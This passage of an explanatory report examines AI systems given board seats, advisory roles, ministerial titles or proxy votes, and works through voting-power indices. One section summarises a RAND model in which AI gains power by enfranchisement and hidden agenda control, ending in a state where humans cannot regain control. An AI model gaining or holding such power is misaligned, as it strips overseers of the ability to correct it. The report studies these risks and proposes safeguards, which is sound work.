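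The fund does appear to count SKAI as a member. A stock exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), reports a board of six people after a director was removed on 25 September. The government elected one more human in December, which would make seven, but KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) reports "eight people", so the eighth must be SKAI.

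Suppose a board has eight members, including SKAI, and the quorum is half of the members. If SKAI counts as present, three humans can hold a valid meeting. If SKAI does not count at all, the board has seven members and needs four humans. A decision taken by three humans and SKAI could therefore be valid or void, depending on whether SKAI counts, which the companies act does not specify.

This could be expensive for people outside the fund, because the board sets the terms of large borrowings and approves the pricing of shares. A director who was absent or voted against a decision can challenge it in court if the board broke the required procedure. Shareholders can also sue in some cases, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Ospanov advises investors to consider asking for a written promise of compensation if a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part.

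#### How it has voted

Most public information about SKAI's votes comes from the fund's own officials. On 6 January 2026, BAQ.KZ reported the managing director for digitalisation as saying that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings with three to seven items each, which makes 18 to 42 items in total. The board considered 79 matters at 21 meetings in 2025, so if the six meetings were typical, SKAI dealt with about 23. It gives an opinion on each item and votes accordingly. It voted in favour of practically all of them, as the other directors did.

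The official gave no example of an item that SKAI opposed, so its record is almost the same as that of a member who always votes yes. When everyone else votes in favour, its vote cannot change the result. The record shows that the fund has carried out the procedure of letting an AI system vote, but with no known disagreement to examine, we can't tell whether SKAI's judgement is good or bad.

SKAI's opinions could matter more than its votes if the other directors read them before deciding. The government's account of SKAI's first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), mentions its voting rights but describes no vote. It says SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that the fund would beat its procurement plan. An adviser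 without a vote could have done this.

The figures still need checking. A year later, Kazpravda.kz's *Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026) put purchases from Kazakh companies at about 1.4 trillion tenge, up 45%. That implies about 970 billion for the period for which SKAI reported 721 billion. The two accounts may define a domestic supplier differently, so the gap does not prove that SKAI was wrong. But a director relying on SKAI's number would want to know which definition it used.

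The later account, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Omirgazy, 2026), reports that the fund got a new chief executive on 1 December 2026, and that Kazakhstan's president criticised its ineffective boards and called for reform. It does not mention SKAI, in the president's criticism or elsewhere, perhaps only because the novelty had worn off. Still, the pilot has lost the chief executive who called it a "quantum leap", and the government has a month to propose changes to the fund.

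### Advisers in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE gave its National Artificial Intelligence System a lesser role, as an adviser with no announced vote. According to the Dubai Media Office, the system was to give the cabinet and federal boards technical advice from January 2026, analyse their decisions in real time and make policies more efficient. An adviser does not vote or count towards the quorum, so the UAE avoids the procedural problems that SKAI has caused.

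How the system works in practice is much less clear than its title. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says it supports decisions and improves policy, but gives no example of its advice or of a decision it changed. Neither office explains whether the minutes record the advice, or whether a minister who rejects it has to give reasons. The announced tasks also include both advising on decisions and analysing the results, so the system may end up evaluating its own advice. A cabinet could avoid this by giving the analysis to its auditors.

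International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi investment group, created a seat for an "AI Observer" named Aiden Insight, a product of the Abu Dhabi company G42. According to Ospanov, Aiden follows the board's live discussions, picks out the main themes, offers analysis and recommendations, and can propose solutions and introduce new ideas. That is more than observing. In the terms of the table, Aiden is an adviser with a broad right to speak, and IHC's directors should judge its influence on that basis. As with the UAE's system, these descriptions of what Aiden can do don't establish that any director has changed their mind because of it.

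### Diella, a minister in name

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, went further with the title in September 2025, when he presented Diella as an AI minister that would handle public procurement and reduce corruption by limiting officials' discretion. Diella was already an assistant on the government's online services portal. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, is suing the government because she had agreed only to their use for the assistant. Her complaint is about her image, but the same problem arises whenever a body promotes a system, because the people who accepted it in its earlier role haven't agreed to the new one.

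Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". They argued that the president had no authority to create a new ministerial structure. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

According to Radio Nacional (2026), the majority found that the court could not review the decrees in the kind of proceedings the members had brought, because the decrees addressed only the prime minister and created no general rules or new powers. The members' complaint about the separation of powers might have belonged in a dispute over competences, but they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The majority also found that nobody had appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers. It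 regarded Diella as a platform for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently.

The court found that Diella was not a minister, so the constitutional rules on who may be one did not apply. The court says this explicitly in the passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Rama keeps his virtual minister only because of this finding, which also means that the checks on a minister's eligibility and conflicts of interest do not protect the public from a system that carries the title.

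The court filled part of this gap with general limits. AI cannot create, transfer or replace powers that the law gives to officials, and an official who uses AI to exercise a power remains responsible for it. Institutions need human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. These remarks went beyond the dispute. One judge agreed with the result but wrote that the individual character of the decrees was enough to reject the request, and that the majority should not have addressed competences and eligibility. Two others dissented and would have struck the provisions down. The decision therefore leaves open whether a differently framed challenge could succeed, and it does not approve AI ministers.

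Most of Diella's recorded appearances are performances. It addressed parliament, which angered the opposition, and spoke at a conference in Berlin about evidence-based government. A commentator in Tirana Times calls it a façade meant to project reform while corruption investigations continue. That is an opinion rather than a finding, but neither the article nor the accounts of the court's reasons describe a tender that Diella decided. Until such a record exists, its documented role is that of a tool with a minister's title, and the title makes the charge of borrowed legitimacy credible.

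### Choosing the lowest role that serves the purpose

A body should give a non-human agent the lowest role that serves the body's purpose. Members should first write down that purpose without mentioning a seat or a vote. For example, they could write "We want to know whether a proposal contradicts our earlier decisions" rather than "We want an AI director."

A tool is enough if a member or the staff can check its output and present it as their own. An adviser is better if all the members need the same analysis and a chance to question it. A proxy is justified when someone with a vote cannot use it well in person and the rules allow a substitute. The body should give a vote of their own only to agents whose consent it needs, usually because they must pay for its decisions or carry them out. Companies and states often meet that condition, but an AI system does not, because its operator can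 give or withhold the consent.

The fund's announced aims for SKAI were more transparency and better-informed decisions. An adviser could serve both by giving directors a written opinion on every item before they vote, which the fund could publish afterwards. If each opinion had to end with "approve" or "reject", the system would have to take a clear position, and its record would be as easy to test as if it had voted. The fund would keep the benefits of giving SKAI a vote without the legal risk.

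The rule should not give an agent an official role lower than the one it already plays. The agent that reportedly plans agendas at Lloyds Banking Group is formally a tool. If its suggestions regularly settle what the directors discuss, the board should treat it as an adviser, identify its contributions in the board papers and let directors question them. Otherwise the rule would hide the agent's influence instead of limiting it. A low role also does not guarantee little influence, since the UAE's adviser could affect far more decisions than SKAI.

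The system's purpose on the water council is to warn members when a proposal would take the river below its safe minimum flow, so it should be an adviser. The council rejects the sixth vote and appoints two human guardians, one nominated by the company and the other by the users' associations. The system sends its forecasts to both guardians, who tell the council where they agree or disagree with it. The company must report any change to the system's instructions before the next meeting. The arrangement lapses after a year unless the council votes to renew it, and giving the system any higher role would need a separate decision.

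## Measuring how much influence it would have

The water council gave its AI system no vote, but the company that runs the system has 4 of the council's 9 votes. With 44% of the votes, the company has nearly two thirds of the power. The town has 22% of the votes but no more power than a users' association with 11%. A designer can calculate these shares of power from the rules before the council votes on anything.

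### Votes without power

When the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, started work in 1958, it had six member states. In its Council of Ministers, West Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other yes votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because every other state had an even number of votes. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, call a voter in this position a "dummy". Comparing votes with population would have made Luxembourg seem powerful, since it had one vote for about 310,000 people and West Germany had one for about every 13.5 million.

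Textbooks often repeat this story without a qualification given in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018). Twelve votes were enough only when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other weighted votes also needed the support of at least four states. If Germany, France and Italy were the only other states in favour, they had the 12 votes but not the fourth state, so Luxembourg's vote decided the outcome. This is one of the 32 ways the other five states could vote, so Luxembourg had a little power under this rule. A body that uses different majorities for different questions therefore needs to calculate influence separately for each majority.

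### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index is a member's share of all the pivotal positions in a body. To find it, list every possible coalition of yes voters and count those in which the member is pivotal. Then divide by the total for all members. If η(i) is the number of coalitions in which member i is pivotal, and there are n members, the index is:

β(i) = η(i) / [η(1) + η(2) + … + η(n)]

The company on the water council has 4 votes, and the quota is 5. Whether its vote changes the outcome depends on how many of the other four members vote yes.

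| Other members voting yes | Their votes | Number of combinations | Is the company pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | No, the proposal fails anyway |
| One | 1 or 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Two | 2 or 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Three | 3 or 4 | 4 | Yes |
| All four | 5 | 1 | No, the proposal passes anyway |

The company is pivotal in 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 coalitions. The town is pivotal in only two, one with the company alone and one with all three users' associations. Each association is also pivotal in two, one with the company alone and one with the town and the other two associations. The total is 14 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 22, so the company's index is 14/22, or 64%, and every other member's is 2/22, or 9%. The town's second vote gives it no advantage over an association, although the four smaller members could not outvote the company without it.

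The company's index is more than three times an equal member's share, so its influence is outsized.

The count gives every combination of votes the same weight, as if each member tossed a fair coin. It also allows only yes or no votes, so a designer has to decide how to treat abstentions. On the water council, an abstention has the same effect as a no because the quota is a fixed number of votes.

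The lawyer John Banzhaf published his approach in 1965 without knowing that Lionel Penrose had worked out something very similar in 1946. Penrose measured a member's chance of being pivotal, which is η(i) divided by the number of ways the other members can vote:

ψ(i) = η(i) / 2^(n − 1)

With five members the divisor is 16, so the company's chance is 14/16, or 88%, and each other member's is 2/16, or 13%. Felsenthal and Machover explain this number in terms of money. Suppose someone will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows nothing about how the members will vote. That person should pay up to £875,000 to control the company's vote, but only up to £125,000 to control the town's.

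The Banzhaf index is suitable for comparing members under one set of rules, but Penrose's measure is better for comparing a member's power before and after a rule change. When Spain and Portugal joined the Community in 1986, Ireland's chance of being pivotal fell, but its Banzhaf index rose because most other members lost more.

### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another index in 1954. Imagine the members joining a proposal's supporters one at a time, in random order. The member who brings the total up to the quota is pivotal, and the index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that happens. As a formula:

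φ(i) = the sum of s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every group of other members that lacks a majority but gains one when member i joins. Here s is the number of members in the group, s! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s, and the top of the fraction counts the orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

Five members can join in 120 orders. The company is pivotal if it joins second, third or fourth. It isn't pivotal if it joins first, because it has only 4 votes, or last, because the other four already have 5. Each position accounts for 24 orders, so the company is pivotal in 72 of the 120, or 60%. The other four members are pivotal in the remaining 48 orders, 12 each.

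| Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Town | 22% | 9% | 10% |
| Each users' association | 11% | 9% | 10% |

The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions of voters as equally likely. The Shapley-Shubik index treats all coalition sizes as equally likely, and all coalitions of the same size as equally likely, so it gives more weight to near-unanimous votes.

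The two indices also suit different decisions. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, which applies the Shapley-Shubik index to today's Council, gives one interpretation of that index as the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that the winning side divides. Felsenthal and Machover point out that no convincing general theory explains how three or more parties bargain over such a prize. Shapley started instead from a few conditions that a reasonable theory should meet, and someone who prefers other conditions could get other numbers. If the water council were dividing a fixed volume of water among the members who voted for the division, the Shapley-Shubik index would be the natural choice. A minimum river flow affects every member however it voted, so the Banzhaf index is better for that kind of decision. Here the two indices give such similar values that the choice hardly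 matters.

### The RAND model of decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) apply similar ideas to AI in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, an American research institute. They ask whether people will still be able to shape collective outcomes as AI systems take over more decisions. The report draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Its model represents a decision process by its decisive coalitions and tracks how these change. It measures how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

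The water council has 32 possible coalitions, counting the empty one, and 16 of them are decisive. The company belongs to 15 of the 16, and each other member belongs to 9. Only five of the decisive coalitions are minimal. Four of these pair the company with one other member, and the fifth consists of the other four members together. The company is in four of the five, and each other member is in two.

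The minimal coalitions are just as uneven in size, since four have two members and one has four. The company needs only one ally to pass something, but its opponents must all agree.

Composition is harder to apply, because every member of this council is an organisation. Under a strict count, no decisive coalition would include a natural person, even with no AI system involved. Recording who decides how each organisation votes would be more useful. The town's vote would then count as human as long as its elected councillors decided it, but not if they handed the decision to software.

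Counting minimal coalitions can also understate a member's power. Luther Martin, a delegate to the 1787 US Constitutional Convention, attacked the assumption that a bloc's power matches its number of votes. As Felsenthal and Machover read him, he measured power by counting the minimal coalitions that a member belongs to. On the water council this gives the company 4 of 12 memberships, or 33%, about half its Banzhaf index. Martin's method gives a lower figure because it leaves out coalitions that aren't minimal, even when the company is essential to them. For example, when the company votes with two associations, either association could leave without changing the result, but the company could not. A designer who reports the minimal coalitions should give the Banzhaf index beside them.

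#### Three pathways

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human control. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. This would happen if the town replaced its councillors' debates with software that approves any proposal below a certain cost. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as the company's system would have with a sixth seat. If the council had given it one vote and kept the quota at 5, there would have been nine minimal coalitions, four of which would have included the system.

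The third pathway is agenda control by AI systems. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people never find out about the options an AI system has excluded.

A designer can account for agenda control, which a count of votes alone would miss, by treating whoever controls the agenda as an extra member whose consent every proposal needs. Suppose the council's staff let the AI system choose which proposals go to a vote, and no member can add one. The five members would pass a proposal in 16 of the 32 ways they can vote, and in each of those the system's choice decides the outcome. On the coin-toss assumption, the system therefore has a 50% chance of being pivotal, even though it has no votes. The company, which has four votes, sees its chance fall from 88% to 44%, because its vote now matters only if the system lets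 the proposal through.

This calculation hides the fact that the system can stop proposals but cannot pass any. In *Elephant in the Room*, a study of voting in the EU Council, Kleinowski recommends looking at minimal blocking coalitions, the smallest sets of members able to stop a proposal, alongside power indices. Under the arrangement just described, the AI system would be a blocking coalition of one, but it would block nothing if every member could add any item to the agenda.

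#### The end state

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A proposal passes only if everyone in that coalition supports it, and nobody outside it can affect the result. Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to recover from such a state if AI systems were in control: the systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many procedures would be costly.

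A single minimal coalition isn't always a bad sign, though. If the water council required all 9 votes, its only minimal coalition would be the whole council, and every member would have a veto. A body can also look safe on this measure when it isn't. The water council has five minimal coalitions, but if the town's budget came to depend on the company, and the town always voted with it, the two would have 6 votes and the three associations would have no power. The designer therefore has to consider who is in each minimal coalition and what is known about which members depend on others, as well as how many minimal coalitions there are.

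Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes settings, including critical infrastructure. A water council could adopt a modest version by requiring every minimal coalition to include at least one organisation where people decide the vote. The report offers a way to measure the loss of human control, but the model alone can't establish how much of that loss has already happened.

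### Preferences and alliances

The company wants to sell water and the associations want it cheap, so some of the 32 combinations will come up often and others hardly ever, contrary to the coin-toss assumption. Members also form alliances, which the assumption rules out.

The early European Community shows how much an alliance can change a member's influence. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had worked closely together since the 1940s. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* considers what would happen if the three chose a position by majority and then cast their 5 votes together. Under the plain 12-vote rule, Luxembourg's chance of being pivotal rises from zero to 19%, the same as Belgium's and the Netherlands', and neither of their chances falls. The assumption that they voted together is based on their history of cooperation rather than on voting records, so the result describes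 what the alliance could have done.

A designer also cannot find an alliance's power by adding up its members' chances of being pivotal. Under the same rule, the chances for France, Germany and Belgium added up to 81%, but as a bloc they would have had a 75% chance.

A mistake about whether an AI system votes independently can reverse the result. In the earlier example, the sixth seat has one vote and the quota is 5. If the system in that seat acted for the river, the company's chance of being pivotal would fall from 88% to 81%, and the new seat would look like a check on the company. If the company controlled the system's vote, the company's chance would rise to 94%. Because the voting rules are the same in both cases, it has to be established who can change the system's goals before any calculation. The same problem arises when members all vote through one AI model, even if none of them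 controls another.

The sociologist James Coleman answers the complaint about preferences in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). He accepts that power under the rules is no basis for predicting how people will behave, but considers it a useful input to such predictions. Felsenthal and Machover likewise separate the power a member has under the rules from the power it has in practice.

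This is a good reply for someone designing a body. Rules usually last longer than the preferences of the people who vote under them, and a town that opposes the company this year may support it after an election. The reply is even stronger for AI systems, because an operator can change a system's preferences between meetings. It is weaker for someone judging an existing body, who may have years of votes and no good reason to ignore them.

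### Measuring power from recorded votes

We can measure a member's influence in an existing body by changing that member's vote on each past proposal, leaving the other votes as they were, and checking whether the result changes. For example, if the water council has voted on 40 proposals and passed them all, we would count how many would have failed with that member's vote changed.

| Who voted yes | Proposals | Pivotal members |
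|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 24 | None |
| The company and the town | 10 | The company and the town |
| Everyone except the company | 4 | The town and all three associations |
| The company and one association, the same one each time | 2 | The company and that association |

The town was pivotal on 14 proposals (35%) and the company on 12 (30%). Based on the rules alone, the town had a 13% chance of being pivotal and the company had an 88% chance. The town's support matters most because the town often sides with the company against the associations. Who lobbies the town is therefore relevant to anyone worried about outside influence on this council.

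No proposal in the record failed, which probably means that members don't put forward proposals they expect to lose. If the company has been stopping proposals privately, its power will look smaller than it is. The 24 unanimous votes don't show whose vote matters, and SKAI's record on the Kazakh fund's board has the same problem. The method also assumes that nobody else would have reacted to the changed vote. If the town had threatened to vote no, the company might have offered an association something for its vote instead.

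A new AI member has no voting record, but the council could ask it to vote on the 40 old proposals and count the results its vote would have changed. The count applies only to the version the council tested, so the council would have to repeat the exercise after any significant change to the model or its instructions.

### Influence that leaves no trace in the votes

An adviser has no vote, so it scores zero on every index, however closely people follow its advice. On the water council, the town and the three associations have 5 votes between them. If all four always voted as the AI system's forecasts suggested, the system would decide every proposal, whatever the company wanted.

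In human diplomacy, too, a member can have more influence than its share of the votes suggests. In 1965 France began boycotting the Council of the European Economic Community. Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, chaired meetings in 1966 at which he proposed a compromise, under which negotiations on a decision that affected a state's vital interests would continue until all members could accept a solution. This gave every state an informal veto. Luxembourg had 1 of the 17 votes, but Werner's position as chair and his good relations with the other governments helped him change how the Council made decisions.

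A designer has to measure the influence of advice separately. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the system handles. The last two are easy to record. The override rate is harder to interpret, because members who never reject the advice may be deferring to it, or the advice may be good.

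A more direct test is to have each member write down its vote before seeing the advice, then vote as usual afterwards. If the two sets of votes give different results on 3 proposals out of 20, the advice has probably changed about 15% of decisions, which the council can compare with how often each voting member has been pivotal. In his own work, Boudreaux similarly lays out his ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

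The test takes more of members' time, since they have to study each proposal twice. They may also take less care over the first vote if they know a forecast is coming, which would make the adviser look more influential than it is. The water council could limit the test to proposals that would lower the river, where the forecasts matter most, and keep the first votes sealed until the meeting ends so nobody feels bound by them.

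## Delegating votes to it

The water council's AI system gives advice but does not vote. One of the users' associations might want to let an AI system vote for it, because its members farm all day and have little time to study proposals. The system would then be the association's proxy and would need a mandate.

### What a mandate has to settle

A proxy's mandate has six terms. The right-hand column of the table shows what one association might choose.

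| Term | What it settles | The association's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which votes the proxy may cast | Charges and repairs, but never the minimum river flow |
| Instruction or discretion | How far the principal has already decided | Oppose any rise in charges above 3%, and otherwise follow the association's written priorities |
| Asking first | When the proxy must consult | Whenever it puts the chance that the association would vote yes between 40% and 60% |
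| Duration | When the authority ends | At the next annual meeting |
| Recall | How the principal takes the vote back | The association's chair can do so at any time before voting closes |
| Onward delegation | Whether the proxy may pass the vote on | Never, and a change of model ends the mandate |

Members of Germany's Pirate Party could use LiquidFeedback, the party's online voting platform, to delegate all their votes, their votes in one policy area, or their vote on a single issue (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, 2015).

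Choosing between instructing an agent and giving it discretion is harder. On the UOMI Network, a blockchain project, AI agents vote for token holders under rules set in advance, according to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026). Anyone can check afterwards whether an agent followed its rule, but the rule doesn't help with proposals nobody foresaw. An agent with discretion can deal with those, though its principal then has to judge how well it did. Requiring the agent to consult its principal before the votes it is most likely to get wrong lets the principal concentrate on those votes.

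LiquidFeedback also let members take their votes back at any time. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that two DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, instead elect seven representatives for six months, and voters cannot withdraw their support in between. A fixed term can suit a human representative who needs time to learn the job, but it does not suit an AI proxy whose operator can change it overnight, because voters could not take their votes back from the changed proxy until the term ended.

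A blockchain can enforce some of these terms automatically. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes permission as a function that takes the agent, its attempted action and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". An agent whose authority has expired then cannot vote, even if nobody is monitoring it. This works for dates, spending limits and lists of permitted votes, but no such function can check whether a permitted vote was the one the principal wanted.

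On LiquidFeedback, a member could delegate a vote to a second member, who could pass it to a third. DAOs currently allow only the first of these steps. For an AI proxy, the nearest equivalent to passing the vote on is replacing the model, so the association's mandate ends when the model is replaced.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who vote as their constituents would, and trustees, who vote as they think best for their constituents. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that their member of parliament owed them his judgement as well as his effort.

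The two models lead to different votes when the representative and the principal disagree. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, had given some of its votes in Uniswap's DAO to delegates. When the DAO voted on expanding to another blockchain, a16z opposed the plan and lost, and several of its own delegates were on the winning side, according to *Blockchain Governance* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024). In the terms used here, those "delegates" acted as trustees. Whether they betrayed a16z or served it well depends on the terms of their mandate.

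Fulay and colleagues class the AI representatives they propose for shareholders as delegates. They also suggest that later versions could predict how an investor would vote with much more time and knowledge, which would make the system closer to a trustee. An investor can check a delegate's vote against what she wanted, but she cannot check a prediction about a better-informed version of herself without doing the studying she delegated to avoid. A mandate should therefore specify whether the proxy follows its prediction of her vote as she is now or as she would be if better informed. If the two differ, the proxy can show her both and ask her to choose.

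### How delegation has concentrated power among people

Liquid democracy systems such as LiquidFeedback let people vote directly or pass their votes to someone else. The Pirate Party's version is the best-documented case. Kling and colleagues analysed its complete record from August 2010 to November 2013, with about 499,000 votes and 15,000 delegations. Most members held only their own vote, while 38 people each held more than 100 delegations. The inequality grew over time.

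Recounting without the delegated votes left 84.9% of the results unchanged. This only approximates a party without delegation, since some members would have voted themselves if they couldn't delegate. The biggest delegates reversed the result in only about a third of the cases where they could have.

This restraint had little to do with shared opinions. Before one member delegated to another, the two had agreed on 61% of the proposals they both voted on, compared with 51% for two random members. Kling and colleagues attribute the restraint to careful choice of delegates, the social pressure of voting in public, and the risk of immediate recall, and they warn that it might not last. An AI proxy feels no social pressure, and the risk of recall restrains its operator only if principals check how it votes. Despite the delegates' restraint, many party members stopped using the platform after a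 debate about whether it was democratic for delegates to hold so many votes.

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik power indices both underestimated how often the biggest delegates could decide a vote. The average member approved 71% of proposals, and a proposal usually needed two thirds, so results were closer than they would have been if each member had tossed a coin.

#### Token holders

In DAOs, low turnout adds to the effect of unequal holdings. Falk and colleagues collected every vote in four large DAOs up to December 2022.

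| DAO | Average number of voters | Average share of all tokens that voted |
|---|---|---|
| Aave | 122 | 3.2% |
| Compound | 72 | 7.7% |
| Lido | 6.5 | 5.6% |
| Uniswap | 773 | 4.6% |

In almost every vote, the three or four largest voters together had a majority. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites a lower turnout of 1% to 2%, but that is a share of voters, whereas Falk and colleagues measured the share of tokens. Having more voters did not spread power much at Uniswap. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) covers 48 Uniswap votes. On average, the largest voter cast 46% of the votes in each and the two largest cast 65%, although concentration gradually fell.

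Pahari and colleagues studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries. The ten largest token holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of them. Delegation increased the top ten's share by more than 5% in a fifth of the DAOs, and by 19.5% in Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. It made almost no difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allow it. Delegation concentrates power partly because holders can usually delegate to only one account. The 0x Protocol lets holders split their votes among several delegates, and it was the only DAO where delegation spread power out.

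According to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), Tally, one of the websites where people choose delegates, can sort them by voting power, by the number of accounts that chose them, or at random, but offers little guidance on which delegates share a token holder's views. People who choose from the top of the list sorted by voting power give more votes to the delegates who already have the most.

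Some holders give up their votes in exchange for money. Curve, a DAO, gives the largest payouts and the most votes to people who lock up their tokens for four years. Many holders let another platform, Convex, lock the tokens for them. They get most of the payout and a token they can sell at any time, and Convex gets the votes. Convex now controls 53% of the voting power in Curve.

#### Savers in investment funds

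Savers in mutual funds make a similar exchange, usually with less thought. Since 2021, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced pass-through voting, which lets investors choose among voting policies that proxy advisers design.

The 2% take-up in Vanguard's pilot is less surprising given how little an investor gains from joining. One person's shares almost never change a result, so spending an hour comparing policies is a waste of time. Each policy also bundles issues together, so someone who supports climate proposals except in the industry she works in may find none that fits.

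Fulay and colleagues also discuss an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors who would study the difficult trade-offs and write guidelines for the fund. Its members would have time to become well informed, but they would have to act as trustees for millions of others, and those who accept the invitation may not be typical.

### When delegation makes a group less accurate

Supporters of liquid democracy argue that concentration is worth accepting because votes flow from people who know less to people who know more. Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia examined this argument mathematically for yes-or-no questions with a right answer. They considered rules under which voters choose delegates using only what they know about the people they are connected to. As Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, no such rule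 can be more accurate than direct voting on some networks without being less accurate on others.

Delegating votes to an AI model can make a group less accurate, even when the model is a much better voter than each member. Suppose 101 people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time. Their majority is right about 84% of the time, because their errors partly cancel. If they all delegate their votes to a model that is right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 80%.

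Whether a group does better by delegating its votes to the model depends on the group's size. If five independent voters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right only 59% of the time, so they would do better with the model. It also depends on whether the question has a right answer. "Will the river run low in August?" has one, but "Who should pay for a new reservoir?" may not.

Delegation can still help if it leaves enough separate voters. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) notes Kahng and his co-authors' finding that a central cap on each delegate's votes can make liquid democracy at least as accurate as direct voting. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) shows that delegation avoids harm in large groups if it raises the average accuracy of the votes cast by at least some fixed amount and the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks towards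 zero as the group grows. A single model that votes for everyone fails the second condition, however accurate it is.

Both results assume that voters make their mistakes independently. Gilbert and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a public report that arrives after people choose their delegates and before the vote. The report might be accurate or misleading, and it affects everyone who reads it.

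Delegating votes to more accurate experts can make a majority decision less accurate if the experts all rely on the same report, even when no expert gains extra weight. Suppose 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, regardless of the report. Each could delegate to a different expert who is right 90% of the time after an accurate report and 40% of the time after a misleading one. If the two kinds of report are equally likely, each expert is right 65% of the time on average. The experts' majority is almost always right after an accurate report but right only about 2% of the time after a misleading one, or about 51% of the time overall. The original voters' majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

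The safest rule that Gilbert and colleagues propose is to delegate only to someone who would do better than you after either kind of report. There may often be no such person, in which case you vote yourself. The same caution applies to AI proxies, since a hundred of them may well read the same misleading forecast.

### How AI proxies are built

There are two main ways to make a language model vote like a particular person. The first is to describe the person's views in the model's instructions, which takes few resources and is easy to correct. The second is fine-tuning, or training the model further on the person's own answers. In 2023 experiments, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues showed that fine-tuned models could reflect individuals' preferences in group decisions. But Fulay and colleagues point out that a model trained only on someone's environmental votes may represent their views on executive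 pay badly.

Their own proposal is for mutual funds. If investor i has put in an amount s(i), that investor's voting weight is a share of the total:

v(i) = s(i) / [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)]

The model reads what it knows about the investor, x(i), and a proposal, p. It then estimates the probability π that the investor would support the proposal. The fund's estimate of its investors' support is the weighted sum:

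support = v(1)π(x(1), p) + v(2)π(x(2), p) + … + v(n)π(x(n), p)

The fund can keep the probabilities or round each one to a yes or a no. It can then split its votes in proportion to the result or cast them all with the majority. These choices can reverse the outcome.

| Investor | Voting weight | Estimated chance of a yes | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 90% | Yes |
| Second | 35% | 45% | No |
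| Third | 25% | 45% | No |
| Fund's estimate of support | | 63% | 40% |

A fund that votes with the majority would support this proposal if it averaged the probabilities that each investor favors it, and oppose it if it rounded each probability to a yes or no. Rounding treats a 45% chance as a firm no, while averaging lets one confident estimate outweigh two doubtful ones. Asking the second and third investors would be better than either method, and the association's mandate requires this in its term on asking first.

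This remains a proposal that no fund has tried with real votes. DAOs are further along in their plans. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed AI voting agents for DAO members in February 2026, and the Near blockchain project has planned its own AI delegates. But *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data from September 2026, concludes that agents in DAO governance are still largely at the design stage.

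### How faithful they are

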